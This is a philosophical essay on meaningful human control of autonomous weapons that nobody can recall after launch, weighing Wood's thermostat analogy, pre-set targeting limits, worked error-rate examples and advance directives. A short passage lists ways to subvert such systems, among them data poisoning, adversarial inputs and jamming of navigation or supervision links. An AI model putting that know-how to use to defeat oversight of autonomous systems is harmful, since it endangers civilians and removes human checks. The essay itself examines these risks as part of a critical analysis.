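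The word "tracing" comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. This example is a problem for the view that control can lie in an earlier choice, since we trace the driver's responsibility back to his drinking because he was not in control of himself on the road. Similarly, an earlier choice might make a thermostat's owner answerable for what it does in the afternoon without giving her control over it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply, in effect, that tracing not only helps to find someone to blame but also requires that there be people able and motivated to prevent a bad outcome. Those people have a kind of control, though they can exercise it only while something can still be changed.

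Neither condition rules out every weapon off the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can control a weapon whose effects are distant in space or time, and that future highly autonomous weapons might qualify if they were used only in the right operations. They doubt that following current targeting procedures is enough, because commanders may not understand the weapons well. Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor whom they cite, lists what a general would have to consider before each deployment, from the weapon's range to whether an enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that existing robots fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the legal reasoning about necessity, discrimination and proportionality and are not flexible enough to adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield. Wood thinks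 this standard is too demanding for a machine.

### The sweater and the sick colleague

Wood first considers the ordinary thermostat in his office. A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. That gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat can't detect that reason. He then repeats the case with his smart thermostat, which learns. Its sensors detect how warm Wood is, and it adjusts the temperature until the room feels like 72°F to him. Machine learning improves its estimates by allowing for his clothes or the sun through the window, in ways he can't easily follow. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room to suit him, and the colleague suffers.

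Wood argues, as he does about the locked dial, that the owner failed in a duty but did not lose control. The device did not respond to a moral reason its owner had, yet it stayed under his control, so tracking cannot be necessary for control. Wood adds that international law does not require weapons to track reasons or change their behavior in response to new moral information. He is right that the duty to weigh such information falls on people.

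Wood's smart thermostat is a worse example than his ordinary one. The ordinary thermostat would have held the room at 72°F whatever he wore. The smart one lets the temperature fall, perhaps to 67°F, because it responds only to his body. If he knew this when he put on the sweater, he is like a man who turned down the dial. If he thought a setting of 72 meant the air would be at 72°F, he is closer to the cleaner with the mop handle, and it's doubtful that he controls the temperature at all. Tracing depends on this kind of understanding, and Wood can hardly object to that, since he also insists on competence. His counterexample therefore works only against tracking, and only if he knows how his thermostat behaves.

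### Is the owner part of the system?

Tracking fails in Wood's example if the thermostat has to do all the tracking. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not usually define the system so narrowly. When they introduce the condition, they say that the system whose behavior must vary with moral reasons consists of "the human operators, and the complex system", including the interfaces that help people decide. They later count social and legal rules as a necessary part of it. They also include the surroundings, so a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it has its own lane and never meets one.

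On this wider definition, the system in the office is Wood together with his thermostat, and it responds to moral reasons fairly well. If he had remembered his colleague's condition when he set the thermostat, he would have chosen a warmer setting, and the room would have been warmer. The theory requires only *moderate* responsiveness, and a person who usually remembers his guests' needs still has that on a day when he forgets. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) also treats tracking as a matter of degree, measured by how far a system's behavior varies with its controllers' reasons and goals, so one lapse lowers the degree a little.

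However, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't keep to the wider definition when they discuss weapons. They write that "current robotic systems" cannot track the right reasons, and they list things that the robots themselves fail to distinguish. Someone who read only that passage would conclude, as Wood does, that the machine has to do the moral reasoning. His objection is a fair criticism of that passage, but not of the wider definition.

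Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss a case close to Wood's, in which a commander knowingly uses an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war to carry out a deliberate, unlawful attack. They hold that this weapon satisfies both tracking and tracing. It ignores important moral reasons, but it responds to the commander's reasons, bad as they are. They conclude that meaningful human control does not guarantee good behavior. If a weapon used for a war crime can pass the tracking condition because it does what its deployer wants, then a thermostat that keeps its owner comfortable ought to pass as well. Wood's example would then not be a counterexample, because both sides would describe it the same way.

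The two cases differ in that the commander has rejected the reason her weapon ignores, while Wood would have acted on his if it had come to mind. Somebody could therefore say that the commander's weapon carries out her will, while Wood's thermostat goes against part of his. On that view, the thermostat tracks the forgetful owner's reasons less well than the weapon tracks the criminal's. That would be an odd result for a theory of *moral* control, and the wider definition avoids it by counting Wood's memory and attention among the things that respond to reasons.

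Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also leave open whose reasons count. A system may be under control without always tracking the deployer's reasons if it sufficiently tracks those of designers, legislators or other people. They expect a self-driving car to obey the traffic rules even where its owner interprets them differently. Similarly, a manufacturer could prevent the smart thermostat from ever cooling an office below 68°F, for the sake of visitors nobody has thought about. The colleague would be safer, and whenever the limit applied, the thermostat would track the manufacturer's reasons instead of Wood's.

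If the system can include any person or rule, and the reasons can be anyone's, it is hard to think of a device that fails the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly accept this, saying that people who agree on tracking may still disagree about whether a device meets the condition because they disagree about which reasons are relevant. So no one can use the theory to certify a weapon until someone has settled whose reasons the weapon must respond to, which is a moral and political question.

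### Plans and values behind the setting

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later distinguished reasons by how far they are from a particular act. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI agents and explains it with examples. A proximal reason is narrow and close to the act, such as the intention to brake now. A distal reason is more general and remote, such as a plan, a value or the norms of a profession. A self-driving car might brake, merge and yield perfectly and still fail to track its passenger's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

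This offers another reply to Wood, and in some ways it helps him. A homeowner who sets a thermostat plans to be comfortable through the working day, and perhaps also to keep the heating bill down, but she has no reason for starting the furnace at ten past three in particular. Both plans affect where she puts the dial. If she had cared more about the bill, she would have set it to 66°F, and the furnace would have run less all afternoon. The furnace's behavior therefore tracks her distal reasons through a choice she made once. This explains the thermostat better than Wood does, and it doesn't require the device to recognize any reasons.

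It also shows what went wrong on the day of the meeting. Wood presumably cares about his guests as well as his own comfort. That is also a distal reason, and a much more important one, but it didn't affect the setting because he can only tell the smart thermostat how warm he feels. To respect his colleague's needs, he would have to ask for a room that feels too hot to him. A device can thus track one of its owner's distal reasons very closely without tracking another at all. Before relying on a setting, an owner has to check whether the things she can set cover what she cares about. The commander with an anti-tank weapon has the same problem if she can enter a target's noise and weight but not whether it belongs to a farmer.

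Distal reasons tend to last, so they suit devices that nobody can adjust. An owner who wants a comfortable office at eight in the morning will still want one at four in the afternoon, and a thermostat setting made at eight can easily serve that wish. The need to warm the office for a particular visitor arises with the meeting and ends when he leaves. The morning setting can serve that need only if the owner already knows that the visitor is coming.

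### Reasons that arrive too late

Suppose that Wood hasn't forgotten anything. At eight, expecting nobody, he sets the smart thermostat and the controls lock. At ten his colleague phones to say that he has been ill, mustn't get cold, and will be there in an hour. Wood recognizes that he now has a strong moral reason to warm the room, but he cannot act on it through the thermostat.

Neither reply restores tracking here. Including Wood in the system helps only as long as he can do something, and he has been unable to change the setting since eight o'clock. He has the same concern for his guests as when he set the device, but it now requires something different of him. He could lend the colleague a coat or move the meeting, and then the wider system of people and rooms would respond even though the thermostat could not. If he can't do anything like that, the temperature no longer responds to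 any reason he learned after eight, whereas an owner with an ordinary dial would turn up the heat.

Wood would probably say that the thermostat is still under his control, since it is doing exactly what he set it to do. He does control the setting, but it would be strange to say that he also controls how warm the room is for his colleague. So his counterexample refutes the claim that a device has to recognize moral reasons to be under someone's control, but not the claim that the person and the device together have to respond to those reasons, which they fail to do after the phone call.

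As with the archer's arrow, how much this matters depends on the time between launch and impact. Wood points out that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, yet nobody concludes that riflemen lack control of their weapons. A bullet flies for a few seconds at most, so a soldier rarely learns anything in that time that would have stopped him from firing. A Harpy stays in the air far longer. Suppose its commander launches it at noon over a valley that contains only enemy radars, and fifteen minutes later the two sides announce a ceasefire. The weapon's seeker cannot detect a ceasefire, and the radars below have not changed. Her decision took account of everything she knew at noon, but whether that was enough depends on how likely such news was and how long the weapon would keep searching.

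## Limits set before use

The commander whose Harpy was still searching after the ceasefire could not call it back, but she could have launched it with less fuel. Wood bases most of his argument on choices like this. Some are operational constraints, which limit where, when, for how long or with what equipment a device operates. Others are targeting parameters, which are conditions an object must meet before a weapon engages it. Each limit rules out some things the weapon might otherwise do, and Wood thinks a careful deployer can use these limits to bring a weapon's behavior very close to what she wants.

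Some limits make an outcome impossible, while others only make it rarer. A deployer who cannot step in later needs to know which kind she is relying on.

### Explosive, fuel and sensors

A deployer first chooses which device to use, and that choice sets physical limits on what the device can do. Wood's examples are a weapon that carries a single grenade, which cannot bring down a multi-story building, and one with a range of five miles, which cannot attack a city fifty miles away. No software fault can remove these limits. A small payload and a short range limit the harm a weapon can do, but they don't make it better at picking targets. The grenade can still kill a family in the wrong room, and there may be a village four miles away.

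Leaving out a sensor may not prevent the behavior it is meant to prevent. A weapon without cameras for visible light can't respond to skin color, but it can still discriminate by race, contrary to what Wood says. If most people who drive a certain kind of truck belong to one ethnic group, a weapon that homes in on the sound of that truck will mostly hit members of that group. Leaving out the camera also keeps the weapon from detecting the red cross painted on an ambulance.

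Wood also suggests programming a weapon to deactivate itself an hour after launch. A timer ends a mission more precisely than a small fuel tank does, but the small tank is safer because a drone without fuel comes down even if its timer fails. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, describes other fail-safes that a user can set before launch. The weapon might stop, destroy itself or return to a chosen area if it malfunctions or goes outside its allotted space or time. These fail-safes work only if the weapon detects the fault, and a drone that has miscalculated its position may not detect that it has left its allotted area.

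### Place and time

A geographic boundary protects things that stay outside it. A weapon that stays within its permitted area will not hit a hospital ten miles outside that area. Inside the area, people and vehicles move, so the choice of place and time only affects how likely the weapon is to meet something it should not strike. Wood's anti-tank weapon can mistake a bulldozer or a large farm machine for a tank, so he would keep it away from farmland and construction sites, or use it at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out on their machines but enemy tanks may still be in the field.

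Boulanin and colleagues treat duration as a separate risk, because the longer a weapon operates, the more likely it is that a civilian will enter the area or a soldier will surrender. If a system has to run for a long time, they want narrower target profiles, tighter boundaries and more fail-safes.

A deployer can also modify a site instead of choosing a different one. Armed forces already restrict who comes near sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and autonomous air defenses. They can declare exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and put up barriers and warning signs on land. Signs keep out fewer people than fences do, because they work only on those who read and believe them. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that such measures can do enough in populated areas. They add that clearing an area does not release anyone from the duty to judge whether an attack is lawful.

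### Profiles, thresholds and lists

A target profile describes an object by properties such as heat, weight, speed or electromagnetic signature. Wood's weapon might engage only objects that match a tank's radar profile and are both loud and heavy. This profile excludes bicycles and, if the sensors work, cars. It doesn't exclude other objects that share those properties with a tank, and it can't detect changes that don't affect them. A tank whose crew is trying to surrender is as loud and heavy as before. Because legal protection can change so quickly, Boulanin and colleagues hold that a technical profile alone is not enough to prevent unlawful strikes.

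Many recognition programs attach a confidence score to each identification, and a deployer can set a threshold below which the weapon must not engage. A higher threshold usually means fewer mistaken strikes and more tanks that escape. But it can't guarantee that any particular mistake won't happen, because a program can be confident and wrong. Kate Devitt of the Australian organization Trusted Autonomous Systems gives an example in her chapter *Meaningful Human Command* (not the 2026 paper of the same name on military robots). A sensor on a ground vehicle reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck. A commander can rely on that report in normal light, among objects much like those in the training data. But the figure only measures how well the object fits the program's model, so the sensor might also report 95% for cardboard cut-outs of wheels, or for another vehicle in fog.

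A no-strike list specifies what a weapon must not attack. A deployer can enter the locations of schools and hospitals, as Boulanin and colleagues suggest, or markings for the weapon to recognize, as Wood suggests. The list prevents the weapon from selecting a building only if someone has recorded the building correctly and the weapon can identify it. It does not protect a school that moved into a barn after the list was made, and a strike on a neighboring house may still damage a clinic that is on the list.

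### Where supervision fits in

Boulanin and colleagues sort control measures into three groups: controls on the weapon's parameters of use, on the environment, and through human–machine interaction. Everything described so far belongs to the first two groups. The third covers supervising the weapon and intervening in its operation, which nobody can do when the human is off the loop.

Boulanin and colleagues want all this control because the user of an autonomous weapon, like the person who launches a Harpy, does not choose exactly what it will strike. They therefore want the user to be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects where it will operate, and to exercise judgment and intent in each specific attack. They don't accept earlier decisions as a substitute. An engineer may have set excellent limits at the factory, but she made no judgment about the place and time of a particular attack.

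Boulanin and colleagues write that every foreseeable situation calls for a combination of all three kinds of control, which would rule out any weapon without a person on the loop. But they then make an exception for weapons aimed at objects. For these, a person on the loop might not be necessary in "some narrow circumstances", for instance where the other two kinds of control make it sufficiently certain that protected people and objects are not at risk. Wood's anti-tank weapon, used at night and far from any farm, comes close to meeting this condition. They do not extend the exception to weapons aimed at people, because a fighter can surrender or a civilian can take up arms at any moment, and settings made in advance cannot adjust to that. They therefore concede Wood's principle for a small class of weapons, though since 2021 the ICRC itself has called for supervision and timely deactivation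 as well.

### Making the rules and carrying them out

Somebody sets a limit, and later a machine acts on it. Sean Welsh, whose terms Wood borrows, describes these steps as two loops in The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*. A policy loop produces the targeting rules, and a firing loop then selects and engages targets. Welsh considers it critical who or what makes the rules, because robots, unlike humans, follow them mechanically.

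Wood holds that control depends on the policy loop. The mines that the Confederates laid in the American Civil War, Welsh's example of early weapons off the loop, illustrate this. No operator took part in the firing when a ship or soldier set off a mine, but people had already made the policy, roughly to explode on contact, and chosen the river or road where the mine lay.

Welsh notes that many people use "autonomous" to mean something more visionary, an AI that would discover its own targeting rules through unsupervised machine learning. Such a machine would also leave people out of the policy loop. Wood avoids the problem by excluding weapons that learn in the field.

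Learning before deployment can cause a related problem. A deployer's rule may be to engage tanks, while the recognition program applies a pattern that it extracted from training data and that nobody wrote down. The weapon may then follow a different rule from the deployer's, as happened with a program that sorted wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Calling her part "policy" doesn't help unless she, or someone she can trust, has tested whether the rules match.

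### Ten tanks and ten bulldozers

Wood gives no error rates for his anti-tank weapon, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the weapon engages 95% of the tanks it meets and 30% of the bulldozers. By day it meets ten of each. On average it will engage 9.5 tanks and 3 bulldozers, so 3 of its 12.5 expected engagements, or 24%, are wrongful.

Now the deployer sends the weapon at night. The ten tanks are still there, but she expects only 0.2 bulldozers, or one on perhaps one night in five. The weapon still engages 30% of the bulldozers it meets, so it engages an expected 0.06 bulldozers. The wrongful share falls to about 0.6%, although the weapon has not changed.

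She could instead keep the daytime mission and require two sensors to agree. Suppose each sensor accepts 95% of tanks and 30% of bulldozers, and their errors are independent. Both will accept a bulldozer only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and a tank about 90% of the time. The weapon then engages, on average, 0.9 bulldozers and 9 tanks, so about 9% of its engagements are wrongful. More tanks escape, roughly one in ten instead of one in twenty.

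| Invented case | Tanks engaged | Bulldozers engaged | Wrongful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, one sensor | 9.5 | 3 | 24% |
| Night, one sensor | 9.5 | 0.06 | about 0.6% |
| Day, two sensors with independent errors | 9.0 | 0.9 | about 9% |
| Day, two sensors that always err together | 9.5 | 3 | 24% |

The last row matters because independence is a strong assumption. A bulldozer with a large diesel engine is loud and also shakes the ground, so vehicles that fool the weapon's microphone are quite likely to fool its vibration sensor too. If they always do, the second sensor adds nothing. Wood is right that reliability increases with several kinds of sensor data, but how much depends on whether the sensors fail for different reasons. Adding a camera to the microphone would probably help more than adding a vibration sensor.

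All four rows follow from one formula:

*wrongful engagements ÷ rightful engagements = (bulldozers ÷ tanks) × (rate for bulldozers ÷ rate for tanks)*

The first factor describes the place and time, and the second describes the weapon. Cutting either to a fiftieth has the same effect on the result. The deployer can get the night's result by waiting until dark, while engineers would have to reduce the weapon's rate for bulldozers from 30% to 0.6% to get it by day.

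The formula does not include limits on payload. If the weapon carries only one charge, it can strike at most one bulldozer by day instead of three, but the chance that its single strike is wrongful is still roughly 24%.

The share can also be misleading. Suppose the tanks withdrew that afternoon. Anything the weapon strikes at night will then be a bulldozer, so the wrongful share is 100%, yet the expected number of wrongful engagements is still only 0.06. A deployer needs the number to know how much harm to expect, and the share to judge whether the attack achieves enough to be worth any harm.

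### Why an easier place can replace a better device

The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby stated the general principle in 1956 and called it the law of requisite variety. By variety he meant the number of different states that something can take. In words, a regulator can hold a result steady only if its responses are varied enough to match the disturbances it meets. The simple form is:

*number of different outcomes ≥ number of different disturbances ÷ number of different responses*

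The formula assumes that if a regulator responds to two different disturbances in the same way, the outcomes will differ. With twelve disturbances and three responses, there will be at least four outcomes. Someone who wants only one outcome can build a regulator with twelve responses, or use the one with three responses where only three of the disturbances occur. The law gives a minimum, so a regulator with enough responses may still use the wrong ones.

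*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to a thermostat. If the furnace is too weak to warm the room during a blizzard, the system lacks the variety to cope with its environment. It also lacks variety if it measures the temperature only once a year, however powerful the furnace is. The owner could replace the weak furnace with a stronger one, but the weak one would work well in a house on a mild coast.

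The anti-tank weapon has two responses, to engage or to hold fire. That would be enough if its sensors could always tell tanks from bulldozers, but they can't for three bulldozers in ten. At night there is almost nothing to tell apart. Wood's two main remedies are to add another good sensor, which gives the weapon more variety, and to choose the place and time of use carefully, which reduces the variety in its surroundings.

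Chin and colleagues also distinguish a system's intrinsic variety, what it could do, from its effective variety, what it will do as configured. A powerful furnace set never to run at full power has less effective variety than intrinsic variety. A deployer can reduce a weapon's effective variety without noticing. Wood mentions that a tank crossing soft ground may produce hardly any vibration. If the deployer requires every sensor to confirm a target there, the weapon may never fire, which makes it harmless but useless. Wood would let her switch off the vibration sensor in such terrain. She then gives up a safeguard against attacking bulldozers, so she needs to be surer that none are in the area.

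A related theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby holds that a good regulator must have a model of what it regulates. A simple weapon has a very poor model of a valley. The deployer has a better one, since she knows that construction crews go home at six, and she uses it when she restricts the weapon to the night. But her knowledge enters the weapon only through its settings, which don't change after launch.

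### What the deployer has to know

The 0.6% depends on estimates of the weapon's rate for bulldozers and the number of bulldozers, and either may be wrong. If engineers measured the 30% on a dry test range with one model of bulldozer, the figure may not hold for an older model in the rain. Boulanin and colleagues want testers to show how a weapon behaves in different scenarios, but they say that complete predictability is technically impossible because engineers cannot foresee every situation. They expect the problem to be worse where a machine-learning program selects the targets.

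The number of bulldozers is probably harder to estimate. At harvest time, farmers may work through the night. If four large farm machines are out, and the weapon confuses them with tanks as often as it does bulldozers, it will engage 1.2 of them on average, and the wrongful share will rise from 0.6% to about 11%. The deployer may have done everything Wood asks of her except check when the harvest falls. Chin and colleagues warn that people who design a control system may not fully know the variety of its environment beforehand, especially where the environment includes other people, whose habits change.

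Unlike a thermostat, the anti-tank weapon has no feedback to correct the deployer's mistakes. It doesn't count the bulldozers in the valley and compare the total with her estimate. Her limits therefore have to include a margin for her own mistakes, which should be wider when she knows less about the place.

### Opponents and tired staffs

The calculation also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to make it wrong. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an American advocacy group, lists data poisoning, adversarial inputs, electronic warfare and behavioral manipulation as ways to turn an opponent's reliance on autonomy into a weakness. Some countermeasures would be very easy. An enemy who learns that the weapon flies only at night can move his tanks by day, which wastes the attacker's mission but harms no civilians. If he instead parks the tanks beside a row of excavators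 with their engines running, the deployer's estimate of 0.2 is off by a factor of fifty or more.

A weapon can keep to a set area only if it can work out where it is, so jamming satellite navigation may cause it to leave that area. Boulanin and colleagues observe that an opponent can also jam the link through which a person would supervise the weapon. They conclude that this risk makes other controls more necessary, such as restrictions on targets and a fail-safe mechanism. So even armed forces that insist on an override need good limits for when the link fails.

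Pressure from the deployer's own side may do as much damage. Suppose the anti-tank weapon has to stop at dawn, and several nights have passed without a tank. The staff proposes to let the next flight continue until ten in the morning, when five bulldozers will have started work. If ten tanks appear, the weapon will engage about 1.6 bulldozers instead of 0.06, and the wrongful share will be 14%. A commander who accepts the proposal changes only the stopping time. She is still setting limits in good faith and can still say that she restricted the time and place.

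Physical limits, such as the size of a fuel tank, are harder to change during an operation than settings are. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand, in calmer conditions, which settings a commander may use and who may relax them. Amoroso and Tamburrini call it "boxed autonomy" when a person confines a system to an operational box. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reports that they later proposed if–then rules to govern such arrangements. The "if" part specifies the mission, where the weapon will go and how it will do its task, and the "then" part specifies the human control that combination requires. Under such a rule, a flight after dawn over a construction site might require a supervisor, and the staff could not remove that requirement by rewriting the orders.

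Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on American policy, considers the use of these weapons a gap in the US Department of War's rules and proposes to fill it with a framework of certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Of these, Wood discusses restrictions most. Authority matters just as much in the example of the tired staff, because a restriction that the commander can lift alone holds only as long as she is willing to keep it.

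### Orders written in advance

Devitt's main proposal is the advance control directive, which people would prepare without time pressure to authorize what an autonomous system may do while nobody can communicate with it or intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, in which people set out what medical treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Her less controversial examples are robots that search a collapsed mine for survivors, smart torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic defenses against cyberattacks. The proposal covers systems that are too fast for people to follow, as well as systems so slow that any supervisor would get bored and stop paying attention, such as underwater vehicles on long patrols.

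Most of the work would go into preparing the directive. A commander would go through simulated scenarios with lawyers, engineers and operational experts. The team would slow down a cyber defense so that people could follow each step, and speed up an underwater patrol so that its rare decisions came one after another. The directive would describe the device and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather it is fit for, and its authorized missions and settings. It would set out the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records the system must keep for later review.

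Devitt argues that if a particular use of an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should state the justification so that others can examine it. She does not claim that such a directive would make a weapon acceptable. She uses Australia's existing controls on autonomous weapons to illustrate what a directive would contain, but Australia has not committed to the idea.

A directive would probably help most when a commander is under pressure to loosen the limits. To extend the flight until ten in the morning, the commander would have to amend a signed document, and everyone would know who had done it. The directive would help less with dangers nobody foresaw, because a simulation contains only the farm machines that someone thought to include. Devitt also expects commanders' individual risk profiles to change what the systems may do, so two directives for the same weapon could differ a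 good deal.

The medical comparison has limits too. Patients write instructions about their own bodies, but the people near a target haven't agreed to anything. A doctor at the bedside can also interpret an unclear instruction or notice that it doesn't fit the case, which a weapon can't do. Devitt accepts that orders for machines will have to be more analytical than orders for soldiers, with many more options and branches worked out beforehand.

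The 2026 paper with the same title, *Meaningful Human Command*, starts from mission command, a tradition of shorter orders that many Western armies profess to follow. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve the purpose. The paper presents this as a better model for advanced military robots than "meaningful human control", which it associates with micromanagement, but finds that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. A soldier ordered to hold a bridge will usually stop firing when refugees start to cross, because he understands what the order is for. If a weapon that nobody can recall receives only the purpose and a few constraints, its program has to determine everything else, so the deployer needs to know what the program will do before she releases the weapon.

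## Controlling a device and controlling its results

A person who deploys an autonomous weapon may know it well and send it out only at night, and it may still strike a bulldozer. Wood argues that she was still in control. People never have full control over outcomes, he says, only over their actions and the processes they set in motion. Someone who chooses a risky tool can therefore control the tool without controlling its results.

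### Bullets, grenades and wind

Wood supports this with weapons that contain no software. A man who fires a gun blindly into the air doesn't have meaningful control over exactly where the bullets land, but Wood thinks he clearly has meaningful control over the gun. He is just using that control in a negligent, dangerous and criminal way.

In another case, a soldier comes under fire from a building and can't reliably shoot back, so he throws in a grenade. He knows there are enemies inside, that a grenade is his best and perhaps only way to stop them, and that stopping them matters enough to justify some risk to civilians. He wants to hit only the enemies. If the blast also kills a civilian, Wood calls this bad luck, not a loss of control. Nobody can predict exactly how the fragments will scatter, but the soldier controls where, when and with what precautions he uses the grenade.

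Wood argues that the blind shooter has meaningful control. If the shooter lacked it, soldiers would also lose it whenever wind pushed a shot off course. Meaningful control would then require fair weather, which is absurd.

This argument doesn't work, because control over where a shot lands comes in degrees. A rifleman who hits his target 95 times in 100 on a still day might hit it 85 times in a breeze, and he can correct his aim or wait for a lull. The blind shooter has no target and corrects nothing. We can therefore consistently say that the rifleman has meaningful control and the blind shooter doesn't, even if it is hard to say how much wind would take away the rifleman's control.

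Suppose two soldiers throw identical grenades into identical buildings for the same good reasons, but only one of the buildings has a family in it. Both soldiers had the same control over their grenades, since they knew and did the same things. So a bad result doesn't by itself prove a lack of control, and this also applies to the deployer whose weapon struck a bulldozer.

But the grenade doesn't show that people never control outcomes, and Wood is inconsistent on this point. He says that setting his thermostat gives him guidance control over "the resulting temperature", which is an outcome. His careful claim is that nobody has *full* control over outcomes. That is true, but it leaves open how much control a deployer needs. Control over outcomes ranges from a lot, for the owner of a thermostat, to hardly any, for the blind shooter.

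### Software as a means of control

McFarland makes a stronger claim in his 2018 post on the ICRC's blog. He describes an autonomous weapon as a computer running software that people wrote, and argues that this software is itself a means of human control, whether or not anyone can intervene while it runs. Unless it malfunctions, the weapon carries out a decision process that people specified earlier. A commander choosing between this weapon and an ordinary one is therefore choosing between a process that someone defined in advance and a decision that someone makes live. McFarland applies this argument even to software that learns, because people also write its learning procedure.

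Wood bases control on the deployer's choices and excludes weapons that learn in the field. McFarland's claim depends on neither step, but McFarland also doesn't identify who has the control. The programmer may have left the company years before the launch, and she never made any decision about this valley. A commenter on the post similarly asked whether a programmer's choice of software design corresponds to the weapon's later assessment that an object is a military target.

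Another reader could not see how programmers would control what a machine later learns. The reply under the post is that developers would have to limit the machine to learning behavior they can guarantee is lawful and ethical. It leaves open whether developers must foresee every change or only keep changes within limits, and whether lawyers must review the weapon again each time it learns something significant.

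McFarland's claim alone would imply that every programmed device is under human control. A computer worm still runs its author's instructions after he has lost track of it, but it would be odd to say that he controls what it does. McFarland avoids this implication by adding a requirement for meaningful control: people must take whatever measures are necessary, human or technical, to ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and respects all legal and ethical constraints. The blind shooter fails this standard, since he has done nothing to ensure that his bullets miss people. Read strictly, the standard might also exclude the soldier with the grenade, who can't *ensure* that the building contains no civilians.

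### Does the blind shooter foresee enough?

The blind shooter is an awkward example for Wood because "meaningful human control", in this debate, means the control that a permissible use requires. If a man has it while he commits a crime with bullets he can't direct, almost any control seems to count as meaningful.

Wood considers a system to be under meaningful human control if its user knows it well enough to reasonably foresee the outcomes it will bring about, and knows how to set constraints that would narrow them. Whether the blind shooter meets the first part of this condition depends on how precisely he has to foresee the outcome. He can foresee that the bullets will come down somewhere in the area and might hurt someone, but not where they will land or whether they will hit anyone. If that is enough, almost any adult with a gun meets that part, but if he needs to foresee the outcome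 more precisely, he fails, and Wood is wrong about his own example.

The second part concerns what a user *knows how* to do, whether or not he does it. An expert marksman who fires into the air still meets the condition, because he knows that he could fire into a sandbank instead. A child who finds a pistol doesn't meet it, and neither does a recruit who thinks his grenade contains only smoke, or a commander who wrongly believes that her weapon can distinguish bulldozers from tanks.

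So the objection goes too far. Wood's condition excludes people who don't understand their weapons, and there may be many of them, but it doesn't exclude recklessness by people who do. Wood could accept this, because he treats meaningful control as at least a minimum condition for using a weapon and leaves the rest to other rules. If a weapon is too unpredictable, he sees the main problem as a possible breach of the duty to distinguish military targets from civilians, rather than a lack of control.

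That position is coherent, but it makes his conclusion less important. Showing that an off-the-loop weapon is under control in this sense means showing that its deployer understands it and could have limited it. The campaigners who demanded control over attacks wanted to know whether the deployer had actually limited who would get hurt.

### How reliable, how direct and how risky

Chin and colleagues define control by its results, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world, or a range of states, that somebody wants. It can't be inevitable, so nobody controls the sunrise. Reliability also can't come from chance alone, so an honest lottery player isn't in control even when she wins.

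By this definition, whether the blind shooter is in control depends on what he wants. He succeeds every time if he wants to make a noise at a wedding, but he can hit a particular roof only by luck. If he also wants to hurt nobody and fires over a town, most of his bullets will probably land harmlessly, but only by chance. If he first drives out to an empty desert, he avoids hurting anyone through his choice of place, although he still doesn't know where any single bullet will land. Wood hopes that limits on where a weapon operates will work in much the same way.

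A soldier who throws a grenade into a building can reliably stop the shooting from it, but not reliably hit only enemies, because he doesn't know who else is inside. A rifleman shooting in wind controls where his shots land as long as he can correct for the wind often enough.

This seems a better standard than Wood's because it connects control to results without requiring anyone to foresee every detail. But Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what counts as reliable, so a commander could gain control by choosing an easier goal. If her goal is to destroy something in the valley, even a very poor weapon will achieve it almost every time. For weapons, the goal has to include sparing civilians, and the commander can't be the only one who decides how reliably she must achieve it.

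Chin and colleagues also hold that staying in control requires the ability to keep setting and resetting goals. A deployer can't reset the goal of a weapon she has already released. But they allow that someone can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. A commander who can't change tonight's flight can still change tomorrow's, which helps her campaign but does little for the people under tonight's flight.

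The philosopher Sven Nyholm, in 2022 work summarized by Chin and colleagues, describes several dimensions of control. It can be direct or indirect, and robust or unrobust. Control is robust, roughly, if it would survive a change in circumstances. The blind shooter has direct control over the gun, since his finger is on the trigger, but he has no robust control over where the bullets land, because a slightly different angle would put them in another street. The owner of a thermostat has only indirect control over the temperature, but that control is robust because feedback keeps the room near 72°F in both mild and bitterly cold weather.

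The soldier has direct control because he throws the grenade himself. His control over stopping the enemy is probably also fairly robust, but his control over sparing civilians isn't, since it depends on none being there. Wind can affect how robust control is without changing how direct it is. A skilled rifleman and a beginner both pull their own triggers, but the skilled rifleman can hit the target in a breeze that would make the beginner miss.

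Nyholm's distinction helps to explain why the thermostat and the blind shooter lead to opposite intuitions. The shooter has direct control but not meaningful control, so directness isn't enough. But we can't tell from the two dimensions how much robustness is enough. Nyholm also points out that self-control is usually good, but control over other people can amount to slavery.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp propose a minimum level of control based on risk. They defined a "control gap" in 2023 and restated the definition in *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024). An agent has a control gap if its actual causal control is less than the moral control it ought to have or at least emulate. Moral control is the ability to recognize moral reasons and act on them. A machine that lacks this ability may still emulate it by behaving as if it responded to moral reasons.

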